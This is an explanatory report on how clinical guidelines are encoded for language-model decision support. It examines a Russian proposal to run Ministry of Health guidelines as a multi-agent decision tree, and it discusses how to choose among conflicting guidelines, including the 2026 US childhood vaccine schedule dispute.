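# Encoding clinical guidelines in language-model systems under clinical and ministerial control

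## Clinical guidelines, language models and what encoding means

A clinical guideline is an official or professional document that recommends how to diagnose and treat a condition. Russian sources call these "clinical recommendations". Each guideline has an owner, which is the health ministry, national institute or medical society that approves the text and can change it. The best-known owner in England is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body of the Department of Health and Social Care. Researchers often use NICE guidelines as test material, partly because NICE publishes much of the work behind them.

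Guidelines are long, and a doctor needs only the few sentences that are relevant to the patient. Ministries, guideline owners and hospitals are now trying to deliver those sentences through systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these projects encode the guideline, which means rewriting it in a form that a computer can apply to a patient. Encoding is hard mainly because guideline authors write for colleagues, who fill in what the text leaves out.

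### How a guideline is made and graded

Work on a guideline starts with a question narrow enough for a literature search to answer. Developers usually frame it by population, intervention, comparison and outcome. They then search for studies, discard most of them as irrelevant, extract the results from the rest and pool those results where the studies are similar enough. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model system under expert supervision on 12 sets of material from NICE's eye-disease guidelines. The searches returned 25,744 records, of which 1,369 remained after a check of titles and abstracts and 135 after a reading of the full text.

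A panel of clinicians and methodologists, often with patients among them, then weighs the remaining evidence. Many panels use a structured form that sets out benefits, harms, costs and other considerations. *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool* describes one family of such forms, with versions for treatments, tests, coverage decisions and public health measures. The panel agrees on a wording, and the guideline owner approves and publishes it. Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, put the traditional development cycle at 18 to 24 months, and Lin and colleagues put the typical interval between updates at more than two years.

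The panel assigns two grades, and anyone encoding the guideline has to keep them separate. One, certainty of evidence, is the panel's confidence that the effect measured in the studies is close to the true effect. Under the most widely used scheme, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), panels rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating when flaws in the studies could have biased the results, when results disagree, when the patients or treatments studied differ from those in the question, when there is too little data for a precise estimate, or when unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished.

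Strength of recommendation is how firmly the panel wants clinicians to act. A strong recommendation suits nearly every patient it covers, while with a conditional one the choice depends on the patient's circumstances and wishes. Good evidence often goes with a strong recommendation, but a panel may strongly recommend a cheap and harmless treatment on weak evidence if the disease is deadly, or make only a conditional recommendation on excellent evidence if benefits and harms are nearly equal. All of this takes judgement. The system that Lin and colleagues tested matched the reference certainty ratings 86 per cent of the time with experts correcting it, compared with 69 per cent for a single model working without experts or cross-checks.

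*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a recommendation for detecting pancreatic cancer, from NICE's guideline on suspected cancer, as a worked example. The population is people aged 60 and over. The condition is weight loss together with at least one of diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation or new-onset diabetes. The action is an urgent CT scan. The verb "consider" conveys the recommendation's strength. NICE uses "offer" for strong recommendations and "consider" for weaker ones, for which the evidence of benefit is less certain. Software that displayed this recommendation as "order an urgent CT scan" would identify the right patient and test but overstate the strength of the recommendation.

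### Decision support and language models

Tools that bring such knowledge to the point of care are known as clinical decision support. Qualis Health's *Clinical Decision Support* quotes a standard definition, which covers any process that improves health decisions by supplying relevant, organised clinical knowledge and patient information. Familiar examples include warnings about drug interactions and reminders about overdue vaccinations. Putting guidelines into this form may help. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* cites a trial in which a computerised guideline changed care more than the same guideline on paper.

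Traditional decision support relies on a rule executor, ordinary software that applies encoded rules and always gives the same result for the same input. The input consists of patient facts, the structured statements that the rules need, such as age, symptoms and test results. If the record contains "age 67", "weight loss" and "back pain", the CT rule always applies.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Given some text, it calculates which word fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until these predictions fit the training text. Whatever the model retains of a guideline is therefore spread across those numbers and mixed with earlier editions, other countries' guidelines, textbooks and news articles, so the model has no dated copy to look up.

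This is why a model trained on a guideline is a poor place to keep it. A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. NICE first published its suspected-cancer guideline in June 2015 and was still updating it in 2026, so a model whose training text ended in 2025 cannot contain the latest changes. A later cutoff only partly solves this, because an edition that has circulated for years leaves far more copies, summaries and quotations than one published last month. Models also produce fluent statements with no basis in any source, known as hallucinations. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the reasons for not letting a model make clinical decisions directly. How often current models give superseded advice has to be measured, and will differ between models and between guidelines. Even when a model answers correctly from its training, the doctor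 cannot tell which edition the answer reflects.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the current guideline for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. The guideline owner can then replace the text without anyone retraining the model. A chatbot that searches the web before answering also uses retrieval, but no guideline owner has chosen its sources. In both cases, the model can still misinterpret the passage or match it poorly to the patient.

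### The levels of encoding

A guideline takes several intermediate forms between a published PDF and a working rule. The standard description of these forms has four levels and comes from *A multi-layered framework for disseminating knowledge for computer-based decision support* (2011). Boxwala, Rocha and colleagues wanted encoded guidelines to move between hospitals with different software and different ways of recording patient data. *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, an implementation guide from HL7, the body that maintains the main standards for exchanging health data, specifies what each level contains, and *Data in Diabetic Foot Care* lists who normally writes each one.

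| Level | Contents | Usual author | The CT recommendation at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrative | Published text, evidence summaries, tables | Guideline developer | The sentence as NICE published it |
| 2. Semi-structured | Flow diagrams, decision tables, data dictionary | Clinical expert | A table of yes/no conditions, with written definitions of "weight loss" and "new-onset" |
| 3. Structured | Standard codes and computable logic, independent of any one product | Knowledge engineer | Age ≥ 60 AND weight loss AND at least one of seven coded findings → consider CT, urgent |
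| 4. Executable | Software running in a particular clinical system | Local implementer | A prompt in the family doctor's record system, tied to that system's own codes |

The clinical difficulties tend to arise at the second level, with questions such as how much weight the patient must have lost, over what period, and whether diabetes diagnosed eight months ago still counts as new. A family doctor settles these questions without noticing, but a program must be given the answers in advance. If the encoder supplies an answer and the guideline owner never sees it, the encoder has in effect amended the recommendation.

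A British project soon ran into this problem. *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge* (Scott, Heigl and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers from industry, medicine and universities tried to make NICE's guideline on type 2 diabetes computable. They began with technical standards for executable logic and produced only fragments. They found that NICE's diagram of drug choices, which looks like a flowchart, shows how clinicians think about the problem but does not fully specify a process. They could not code other passages at all, such as the advice to agree an individual target for HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) with each patient. The group fell back to the second level and concluded that a logical model in a form people can read was a more achievable first step.

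A different loss, that of portability, occurs between the third and fourth levels. Content at the first three levels can move between institutions, but executable software mostly cannot, because it is built around local details. *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool* mentions local data codes, details of local services and quirks of the user interface. The boundaries between levels are also loose. HL7 treats the levels as a continuum and reserves the fourth for software running in a clinical system. Gupta and colleagues assign their own rules to the fourth level because a program can run them, although they write that the system is not ready for clinical integration. A claim to have reached "Level 4" therefore does not establish that any clinic uses the product.

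The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a similar set of layers in its own programme, *SMART Guidelines*, which covers antenatal care, HIV, tuberculosis, immunisation and several other topics. WHO started the programme because countries were each translating its recommendations into software, slowly and with errors. The *SMART Guidelines Starter Kit*, a working draft, defines the layers. The first is the narrative guideline. The second is a "digital adaptation kit", a document in ordinary language that specifies for developers the data, decisions and workflows the software must handle. The third expresses the same content in FHIR, HL7's standard format for health data, and the fourth is reference software. The fifth, which *SMART guidelines for national digital health systems* describes as dynamic, consists of "precision health models" and has no counterpart in the 2011 framework.

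The more important difference is that WHO, which owns the guideline, publishes the second layer itself, so much of the interpretation happens before any software company is involved. Scott and colleagues used the WHO kit as their template for NICE, but noted that it was neither a formal standard nor a mature method with strong evidence behind it. WHO is less involved in the higher layers. It does not certify software, and developers attest to their own compliance.

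### Why hand encoding did not spread

Efforts to encode clinical guidelines for computers predate language models. According to *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?*, the first attempts, the ONCOCIN and HELP systems, date from the early 1980s, and several specialised languages followed in the 1990s. Arden Syntax packages each piece of medical knowledge as a small module that checks a condition when an event occurs, such as a new test result. GLIF, the Guideline Interchange Format, represents a guideline as a flowchart that institutions can exchange. PROforma represents a guideline as a network of tasks: decisions to make, actions to take and information to collect. The designers of these languages hoped that non-programmers would be able to write guidelines in them.

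A well-known 2003 comparison of seven guideline languages, including GLIF and PROforma, found that all could represent a guideline as a plan of actions carried out over time. Yet Lin, Arabandi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies*, judged that Arden Syntax, GLIF and PROforma had seen very little practical use.

This is partly because encoding by hand takes knowledge engineers months and invites errors, as Altammami and colleagues point out, and some of the work has to be redone whenever the guideline changes. Patient data were the other obstacle. Hospitals could share the logic in an Arden module, but each had to rewrite the instructions for fetching a blood result or a diagnosis, which were written inside curly braces and followed local conventions. Informaticians still call this the "curly braces problem", and *Retrospective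 checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* traces it to the lack of a standard format for patient data. Even a single organisation could lack a shared standard. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* examined the rule-writing tools at Partners, a large American health system, and found that all of them used local terms and non-standard rule formats.

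Commercial incentives did not help. Scott and colleagues describe several suppliers in Britain each encoding the same guidelines separately and with varying quality, which duplicates expert work and produces inconsistent results. One response is to write the guideline text and its computable version together. *Development of computable guidelines*, which extends a standard checklist for guideline makers, recommends including informaticians in the guideline group and testing draft logic alongside draft wording, partly because this can expose vague sentences before publication.

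Researchers still use the old languages. The programme of a 2026 conference, published by BCS (2026), the British professional body for computing, lists a paper on producing PROforma models from WHO's SMART Guidelines. A first draft now takes less effort, since a language model can propose rules from guideline text in minutes. It is still unclear whether this removes the bottleneck or only moves it to checking. Altammami and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of automated guideline development published between 2001 and 2025, 26 of which dealt with encoding. None demonstrated a validated system that ran from literature search to encoding and appraisal inside a working guideline programme.

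### What "trusted" has to mean

Governments tend to ask for "trusted" medical AI, and Russia formally defines the term. For a system that gives guideline advice, "trusted" has to cover three separate questions.

A guideline's owner approves the text, but an encoder, a software company and a model developer may all handle that text before it reaches the doctor, and each can change what the doctor reads. Control means that the owner, or a body acting for it, knows which edition is in use and can have it corrected or withdrawn.

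Scott and colleagues use "fidelity" for the requirement that the encoded version represent the guideline correctly, with nothing missing and nothing added without explanation. Fidelity is necessary for safe advice but not sufficient. A perfectly encoded CT rule can't help a patient whose weight loss nobody recorded, and encoding a poor recommendation faithfully doesn't improve it.

Traceability, as Scott and colleagues use the term, means being able to follow each element of the guideline to the part of the product that implements it, and back again. A doctor who sees the CT prompt should be able to find the rule behind it, the sentence and edition the rule came from, and the patient facts that satisfied it. A rule executor can log all of these as it runs. A language model can cite a source for its answer, but it generates the citation the same way it generates the answer, so someone still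 has to check that the cited passage exists and supports the advice.

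## A complete design: the Russian proposal to run national guidelines as a decision tree

On 13 May 2026 Vadim Turlapov, a professor at Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod, told a Moscow forum on trusted AI how Russia could run its national guidelines as software. His *Platform for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) would turn a Ministry of Health guideline from a document that doctors look up into a decision tree, a branching series of questions in which each answer leads to the next step. The tree would direct the patient's diagnosis, treatment and rehabilitation. Turlapov, Nosov and Shestova (2025) had made much of the argument six months earlier in a short conference paper, *Integration of Trusted Artificial Intelligence into Healthcare Infrastructure*. The plan covers every stage from a guideline's approval to its revision, but most of it has not yet been implemented.

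### What "trusted" and "human" mean here

Turlapov objects that existing definitions of trusted AI are unsystematic, so nobody can say whether a given medical system is trusted, or why. The European Commission's expert group lists seven requirements, from human oversight to environmental wellbeing. Russia defines trusted AI in GOST R 72484-2025, a national standard on healthcare AI terminology. As Turlapov quotes it, trusted AI technologies meet safety standards, follow principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and exclude any possibility of harm to people, their basic rights, society or the state. No system that advises on treatment could meet the last condition if taken literally, because even correct treatment harms some patients.

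His replacement has three properties: human control, safety and explainability. Safety means protection against wrong diagnosis, treatment and rehabilitation, as well as role-based access, reliable storage and defence against attack. He cites four principles of explainability from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two are hard for a language model to meet. An explanation must correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should work only under the conditions it was designed for.

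The proposal uses the word "human" unusually broadly. It covers patients, doctors, families, the population of a town, government bodies, the orders and laws those bodies issue, expert groups, and even ethics and culture. Human control means control by all of these, and much of the argument depends on this breadth. Expert communities and the ministry have already approved the guidelines, so Turlapov, Nosov and Shestova conclude that a system that follows them is under human control from the outset.

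That conclusion holds only while everyone on the list agrees. A doctor who wants to depart from a guideline and the ministry that published it both count as "human", and the definition doesn't rank them. The design needs a separate rule for such disagreements, and its rule gives the doctor the final decision.

### The agents and the two records

Three kinds of agent operate the tree, each a language model with instructions for a particular job and access to the software it needs. The master agent interprets the request, works out the patient's state and picks the next rule. An executor agent handles a single task, such as a CT scan, an ECG or the medical history, and uses retrieval to fetch test results and earlier notes from the patient's record. A validator agent checks whether the actions taken comply with the guideline. Doctors, surgeons and nurses can also act as executors or validators.

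Turlapov plans to package these roles as assistants for the doctor, the patient and the nursing staff. The doctor's assistant combines the master and the validator, which weakens the check. If it misinterprets the patient's case when picking a rule, it may well repeat the error when checking that choice.

Drawing a guideline as a tree makes the advice repeatable only if a rule executor tests the condition at each branch. If the master agent reads the record and picks the branch itself, the tree only informs the model's choice, and two runs on the same patient can end differently. Turlapov has the master agent choose the next rule. He would build it with LangGraph, a toolkit for arranging language-model steps in a graph, which also allows a rule executor to make that choice. Which of the two chooses matters more than the number of agents. Turlapov rates the advantage of multi-agent systems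 over single models as modest, while they process more than ten times as much text and have more than twice the delay.

The proposed starting models are Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both released in 2024 and small enough to run on modest hardware. Compressed versions of DeepSeek's larger models might follow. Running a small model on a hospital's own machines has advantages for privacy and version control. But a small model is a weaker choice for the master agent, which must read a messy record and recognise the patient's state. The case for using one rests on a general comparison of five small models, which did not include a test on this tree.

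The AI and the doctor keep separate records, and each can read but not edit the other's. The AI first writes its decision from the guideline. The doctor reads it and either accepts it or makes changes, and the doctor's version takes effect. The AI then reads the doctor's version and logs it for statistics and possibly for further training. The AI works from de-identified data, while the treating doctor sees the full record.

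Separate records are a good idea because neither party can quietly rewrite what the other advised. Showing the doctor the AI's answer first is harder to defend. Turlapov wants the records to show how the quality of each party's decisions changes and how the two influence each other, but they can't show what a doctor would have decided without seeing the AI's answer. This order also invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Having doctors record a provisional decision first, at least for a sample of patients, would give a fair comparison but take some extra time.

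Turlapov, Nosov and Shestova let the doctor overrule the tree, but they also have the AI monitor whether clinic staff follow the guideline. The system stores each departure as a precedent, so doctors know that overruling the tree will be recorded.

### The tree for acute coronary syndrome

The worked example is acute coronary syndrome, which is a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply and includes heart attacks and unstable angina. The tree starts with the ambulance crew, who record an ECG within ten minutes of reaching the patient. The AI reads the trace and returns a preliminary diagnosis. The main fork depends on the ST segment, a stretch of the trace that shifts up or down when heart muscle is short of blood. Elevation that lasts more than 20 minutes points to one type of heart attack. If the segment is depressed, the diagnosis stays open until the hospital measures troponin, a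 protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A troponin level that rises and later falls indicates a heart attack without ST elevation, and a level that stays normal indicates unstable angina.

The branch determines the treatment. Patients with ST elevation should have coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, within two hours of admission. For other patients, the timing depends on their risk, which doctors calculate with the GRACE score. From admission, the AI supervises the hospital protocol, including further tests, treatment and the wording of the diagnosis, and publishes a daily report on the patient.

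Some of this suits a computer very well, such as the numeric thresholds that people forget. Turlapov's notes to the tree define ST elevation as at least 0.1 millivolts in two adjacent ECG leads. In leads V2 and V3 the threshold is higher, at 0.2 for men of 40 and over, 0.25 for younger men and 0.15 for women. Under another note, patients with two normal troponin results should have further tests after three to six hours, and sometimes later, if clinical suspicion persists. Records don't normally have a field for this suspicion, so either a doctor enters it or the model infers it from the notes. If the model infers it, it has made the clinical judgement that the tree was supposed to govern.

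The tree also relies on web calculators outside the ministry's control, including those for GRACE and kidney function. If a site's owner changed a formula, the system's advice could change without any decision by the ministry. Copying the formulas into the encoded guideline and locking their versions would prevent this.

Other Russian researchers have paid more attention to the encoding. Gribova and colleagues, whose work Turlapov's group cites, keep two linked versions of a guideline, with a structured text for doctors and a formal graph for software. They have used machine-readable guidelines in an online service for diagnosing and treating inflammatory heart disease.

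### How a Russian guideline gets its authority

The decision tree can have no more authority than the guideline it encodes. One or more professional medical societies draft each Russian guideline and send it to the Ministry of Health. According to Turlapov, Nosov and Shestova's summary of the ministry's orders of 2019 and 2023, the department responsible for that field of medicine handles the draft and, if satisfied, passes it to an expert organisation, a federal institution under the ministry. The expert organisation writes a formal opinion on the scientific content, which includes the causes, diagnosis and treatment of the disease, and on administrative requirements: the drugs and devices must have state registration, the doses must match the official instructions, and the procedures must appear in the national list of medical services.

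Under the Health Ministry's draft *Procedure and Time Limits for Endorsing and Approving Clinical Guidelines* (2019), the ministry's Scientific-Practical Council decides whether to endorse a guideline, reject it or send it back for more work. The professional societies approve the endorsed text, and the ministry publishes it on its website.

For a long time the legal force of these documents was uncertain. *The Role of Clinical Guidelines in Organising Medical Care* (Putilo and Malichenko, 2021) describes a period when Russian law did not officially define a clinical guideline or make clear how guidelines related to the state's standards of care. A law that took effect in 2019 made guidelines compulsory, and medical organisations adopted them in stages between January 2022 and January 2025.

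The guidelines are compulsory only within limits. The Health Ministry's *Procedure for Applying Clinical Guidelines* (2025), issued in October as Order 642n, requires state, municipal and private medical organisations to provide care on the basis of the guidelines. They must also create the conditions for meeting official quality criteria, which derive partly from the same texts. But the treating doctor independently chooses how to examine and treat the patient, depending on the disease and the patient's condition. The ministry adds that federal law does not include compliance with guidelines in state inspections of the quality and safety of care. Turlapov's rule that the doctor's decision stands fits this well, but his plan to use software to monitor staff compliance fits less easily, since federal inspectors do not check it.

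Three other provisions of the order affect anyone building such a tree:

- Clinicians must disregard a recommendation for a drug or device that the authorities have withdrawn or suspended, even if it is still in the published guideline. A tree that copied the text perfectly would give the wrong advice. Turlapov proposes to attach current data from the state health information system to each node, which would deal with this, although a plain database lookup would be more dependable than retrieval by a language model.
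- If an organisation lacks the licence, equipment, drugs or specialists for the recommended care, it may arrange telemedicine or refer the patient elsewhere. The tree therefore needs facts about the hospital as well as the patient.
- A doctor treating someone with several diseases may draw on several guidelines. The platform has one tree for each disease, so a patient with a heart attack and failing kidneys would be in two trees at once, and somebody has to decide which prevails when they conflict.

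### AI as author and reviewer

The proposed platform would also help rewrite the guidelines. It would store the path each patient takes through the tree, with names removed, along with every departure and its outcome. The AI would use these records to prepare a new version of the guideline monthly, weekly or even daily, on criteria that the medical community works out and the ministry approves. It would draft the expert opinion on that version at the same time.

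The scheme is weakest at the expert opinion, which Turlapov calls decisive for approval. The official procedure has one body write the guideline and another assess it, so that the second can catch the first one's mistakes. When one system writes both documents, they are likely to contain the same errors. A model that misread a trial while drafting a recommendation will probably misread it again while reviewing the recommendation, and the council will receive two documents that agree. The 2025 paper keeps a later step in which officials give the draft opinion final approval under agreed criteria, but they would start from a review that favours the guideline for the same mistaken reasons. Software could safely handle the opinion's bookkeeping, such as checking registrations and doses, but the scientific assessment needs an author who had no part in drafting the guideline.

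The AI's version would be an interim text until it was approved. In the paper, leading federal organisations could use it first, within an approved experiment. Under the looser terms described in the later talk, organisations could use it on their own responsibility. Order 642n makes no provision for such a text. A hospital that adopted it would be following advice the council had never endorsed, while the ministry still required it to work from the published guideline. Making organisations responsible may settle who is to blame, but it leaves unclear which of the two texts a doctor should follow.

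The patient records are also weaker evidence than they seem. Doctors often depart from guidelines because a patient is frailer or the standard treatment has already failed. If those patients do worse, the departure may not be the cause. How well AI drafts updates from published research is a separate question with its own evidence.

### The aim of 100 per cent, and how far the work has got

Turlapov promises that guidelines will cover 100 per cent of every process of diagnosis, treatment and rehabilitation, and elsewhere that clinicians will carry them out 100 per cent of the time. Full coverage, meaning that the tree has guidance for every step, is an ambitious but reasonable aim. Full compliance is a worse aim, because many recommendations are only conditional and Order 642n protects the doctor's freedom to choose. It would also eliminate the departures from guidelines that the updating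 scheme partly learns from.

Turlapov, Nosov and Shestova offer little evidence that low compliance with guidelines is the problem to solve. They cite a 2025 systematic review, but the documents that did well in it, such as TRIPOD+AI and DECIDE-AI, are standards for reporting AI studies and contain no treatment advice. They give no figure for how often Russian doctors depart from the ministry's guidelines.

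Patients might object too. Fedotov (2026), in a Moscow State University law thesis, *The Use of Information Technologies in Healthcare*, proposes requiring doctors to tell patients when they intend to use AI and to let them refuse. If Russia adopted that rule, some patients would refuse care guided by the decision tree.

Turlapov puts the platform's technology readiness at 3 to 4, which on the usual nine-point scale is between a proof of concept and a prototype that works in the laboratory. Neither the paper nor the talk reports results from patients. Many medical algorithms also lack full clinical validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Technologies*, a 2026 review by Fedorov, Repin, Klevtsova and colleagues, one of whom works at the Ministry of Health. They count 52 registered medical devices with AI in Russia in early 2026, about 53 per cent of them for analysing images,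 and describe most medical AI as an aid to a doctor who makes the decision. A system that steers a patient from the ambulance to rehabilitation would be a much larger step, and would have to be registered first if regulators class it as a medical device.

The pilot covers acute coronary syndrome and heart attack, which form a single pathway because a heart attack is a type of acute coronary syndrome. That is a sensible size for a first trial. Hospitals already hold the ECGs, troponin results and final diagnoses needed to check the tree against past cases before using it to advise on new ones.

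## Choosing whose recommendations the system follows

The source for Turlapov's decision tree is obvious because Russian medical organisations must base care on the ministry's guidelines. Elsewhere, the system's builder usually has to choose. A doctor in London treating a urinary infection may have a NICE guideline, a specialist society's guideline and a hospital protocol, which may recommend different drugs. If nobody ranks them in advance, the search software or the language model determines which one is followed, and the result may differ for the next patient.

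### National, specialist and local guidelines

A national guideline has a public owner, usually follows published methods and covers the whole country. However, it is slow to change, and its writers can't know what each hospital has available. Specialist societies know their field better and often go into more detail, but their members may earn their living from the treatments under review. Societies and national bodies also disagree on basic definitions. The main American heart associations diagnose high blood pressure from 130/80, while NICE uses 140/90 for clinic readings, so a patient who measures 134/84 in a clinic has high blood pressure under the American definition but not under NICE's.

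Guideline researchers pay less attention to local protocols than doctors do. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Clean & Clear*, describe hospital guidelines as doctors' main source of clinical information when treating patients. All six junior doctors they asked at a London neurology hospital consulted the local guidelines more than once a week. These guidelines are broadly based on NICE's but add details NICE cannot supply, such as whom to call and which antibiotic to try first.

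A local rule can rightly differ from national guidance, as with the choice of antibiotic. NICE lists trimethoprim as a first choice for lower urinary tract infection in women who are not pregnant, but only where the risk of resistance is low. The hospital's laboratory has data on how many of its recent urine samples grew bacteria resistant to trimethoprim. If a third of them did, the hospital can reasonably tell its doctors to start with nitrofurantoin, NICE's other first choice. The local protocol would then be applying NICE's condition with better data than NICE has. A system that always ranked national text above local text would disregard that data.

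Other local differences are less justified. A protocol copied from a NICE guideline four years ago may differ from the current one only because nobody has updated it. A workable ranking makes the national guideline the default and lets the local protocol override it on named points, such as antibiotics, equipment and referral routes. Each local exception needs a stated reason, a responsible person and a review date. Guidelines from professional societies can cover questions that the national guideline doesn't address.

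Ordinary software should apply this ranking before the language model sees any text. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which the model first picks a single guideline from an index of topics. The tests used three collections of guidelines: short protocols from University College London Hospital, averaging 746 words, longer ones from Somerset, and NICE guidelines, averaging 5,224 words. If a hospital put its own protocol and NICE's guideline on the same topic into one index, the model would also be choosing whose recommendations to follow.

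### Legal force and the words "must", "should" and "consider"

NICE guidelines are not mandatory in England. NICE expects professionals to take them fully into account alongside the patient's needs and preferences, and the doctors' regulator treats the use of guidelines as part of good practice, as Ive and colleagues note. A doctor can therefore depart from a guideline without permission, but needs a good reason. NICE's technology appraisals, which assess whether the health service should pay for particular drugs and devices, have more force. When an appraisal recommends a drug, the bodies that pay for National Health Service treatment normally have to fund it within three months, but the doctor still decides whether to prescribe it.

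In Germany, medical societies write most guidelines under an umbrella association, the AWMF, which states that guidelines do not legally bind doctors. German law requires treatment to meet the accepted professional standard, and the Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that courts may not simply equate a guideline with that standard. Doctors, hospitals and insurers also sit on the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what statutory health insurance covers and issues directives that are binding within that insurance system. A German hospital may therefore have both a guideline and a directive on the same treatment, and only the directive has the force of law.

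NICE mostly reserves "must" for legal duties, but occasionally uses it where ignoring the advice could be extremely dangerous. German guidelines use "soll" for a strong recommendation, "sollte" for a weaker one and "kann" for an open choice. A language model that translated "soll" as "must" would present advice as a legal obligation. The safest practice is to keep the guideline owner's verb and store any legal duty separately, with a note of whom it binds. The system can then show both "NICE recommends offering this drug" and "the health service has to fund this drug" without the doctor reading either as an order to prescribe.

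Guidelines can also acquire legal force indirectly. No US statute directs the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to publish its childhood vaccine schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026). But many federal and state laws refer to the schedule, or to the advice of the CDC's expert committee, to determine which vaccines insurers must cover and which ones pharmacists may give, so changing one line of the schedule can change what a family pays.

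### The American dispute over childhood vaccines

The committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), normally reviews new evidence in public meetings and votes, after which the CDC's director decides whether to adopt the result. *HHS Announces Changes to Recommended Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026), from CCF, a children's policy centre at Georgetown University, describes how the government departed from this process. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director signed a new schedule that federal officials had prepared without the committee, and the public first learned of it from news stories. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had dismissed all the committee's members in June 2025 and appointed his own.

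The new schedule cut the immunisations recommended for all children from 17 to 11. Rotavirus and influenza vaccines moved to "shared clinical decision-making", in which the doctor and parents decide for each child. Hepatitis A vaccine remained recommended for children at high risk and became a shared decision for others. All the vaccines stayed on the schedule, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised in its *Fact Sheet* that public programmes and standard insurance plans would keep covering them.

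HHS argued that the United States recommended more vaccine doses than any comparable country, and that trust in public health had fallen from 72 to 40 per cent between 2020 and 2024. It wanted to win back trust with more choice and more placebo-controlled trials. The Congressional Research Service found large gaps in this argument. HHS had not explained how it chose the comparable countries, used little American data on the diseases and cited no evidence that weaker recommendations would raise uptake. Trials that give some children only a placebo are often unethical when an effective vaccine exists. Some vaccine scientists do want more research on rare side effects, but that is a weaker claim than HHS needed to support its argument.

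Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children, shows why a recommendation may not transfer between countries. Denmark doesn't recommend the vaccine routinely, because the virus put over a thousand children a year in hospital there but killed only about one every five years. Finland, Norway and Sweden had a similar amount of disease but recommended the vaccine for everyone, because they considered avoiding hospital stays a sufficient benefit. In the United States, the virus caused 55,000 to 70,000 hospital stays and 20 to 60 deaths a year before vaccination began in 2006. A later analysis found a median fall of 80 per cent in those hospital stays. The Nordic countries disagreed mainly about what the programme was for, which a language model could not settle by reading trial reports.

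The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, kept its own vaccine schedule, which covers 18 diseases. Its president, Andrew Racine, told KNKX that the science of vaccines had not changed (*Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids*, 2026). The academy and other medical organisations sued, arguing that HHS had bypassed the established process for making national recommendations.

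On 16 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and the reconstituted committee's votes (*Memorandum And Order On Plaintiffs' Motion For Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (yourlocalepidemiologist, 2026), a newsletter article that openly supported the plaintiffs, summarises the judge's grounds: HHS had bypassed a committee whose involvement Congress requires, the new committee lacked the balance of expertise required by law, and the government had given no adequate reason for abandoning its usual process. These findings were preliminary and concerned procedure, and the judge did not decide which children should have which vaccine.

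The schedule went back to its May 2025 version. The government appealed in April, and on 10 August President Trump signed an executive order that declared much the same 11-disease list to be the country's recommendations. He also wanted doctors to replace the combined measles, mumps and rubella injection with three separate ones once manufacturers offer them in the United States. Public health experts told KNKX that this could take years. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) predicted that the order would have no immediate or sweeping effect, partly because the courts had blocked similar measures.

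The appeal court heard the case on 6 October, and its judges had doubts about the order on appointments. One said he could not tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The court had not ruled by 10 November, when thevaccinecourt (2026), in *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?*, gave the committee's next meeting date as 24 February 2027. Jaxen, a newsletter writer who favours the administration's aims, reports in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that the government has appealed only over the appointments. If so, a government victory would not by itself restore the January schedule.

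### What the system should show during a conflict

In this dispute, an instruction to follow the ministry doesn't specify which text to use. In November 2026 the federal government had a schedule that the court had restored, another that the court had suspended, and the president's list. Rotavirus vaccine is routine in the first and a shared decision in the other two. A system that follows the ministry has to follow the version that is legally in effect, so someone has to read the court rulings as well as the health department's website.

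The argument for following the federal recommendation is that it determines much of what insurers pay for, and that voters can eventually remove the government responsible for it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old man whose doctor recommended a newly approved flu vaccine. He paid 40 dollars for it because, according to his insurer, the federal committee had not recommended it. UA.News' *No new vaccine recommendations issued in the US* reports that pharmacists in some states also can't give a vaccine without that recommendation. A system that ignored the federal position would give families incomplete advice, even if its medical content were excellent.

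Following the academy gives the doctor more stable advice from specialists in children's health. Children's hospitals in Boston, Chicago, Houston and Seattle have said they will keep using the academy's schedule, according to MundoNow's *Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026). But the academy is accountable to its members, and it can't make an insurer pay. A builder who chooses a medical society because its recommendations are right today also needs a plan for when it makes a mistake.

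Showing both recommendations with their sources is the most transparent choice, and it may be the most useful for a doctor facing a worried parent. But it takes time in a short appointment, and it can suggest that experts are evenly divided when they are not. Showing a suspended schedule beside a current one without labelling it as suspended would also be misleading.

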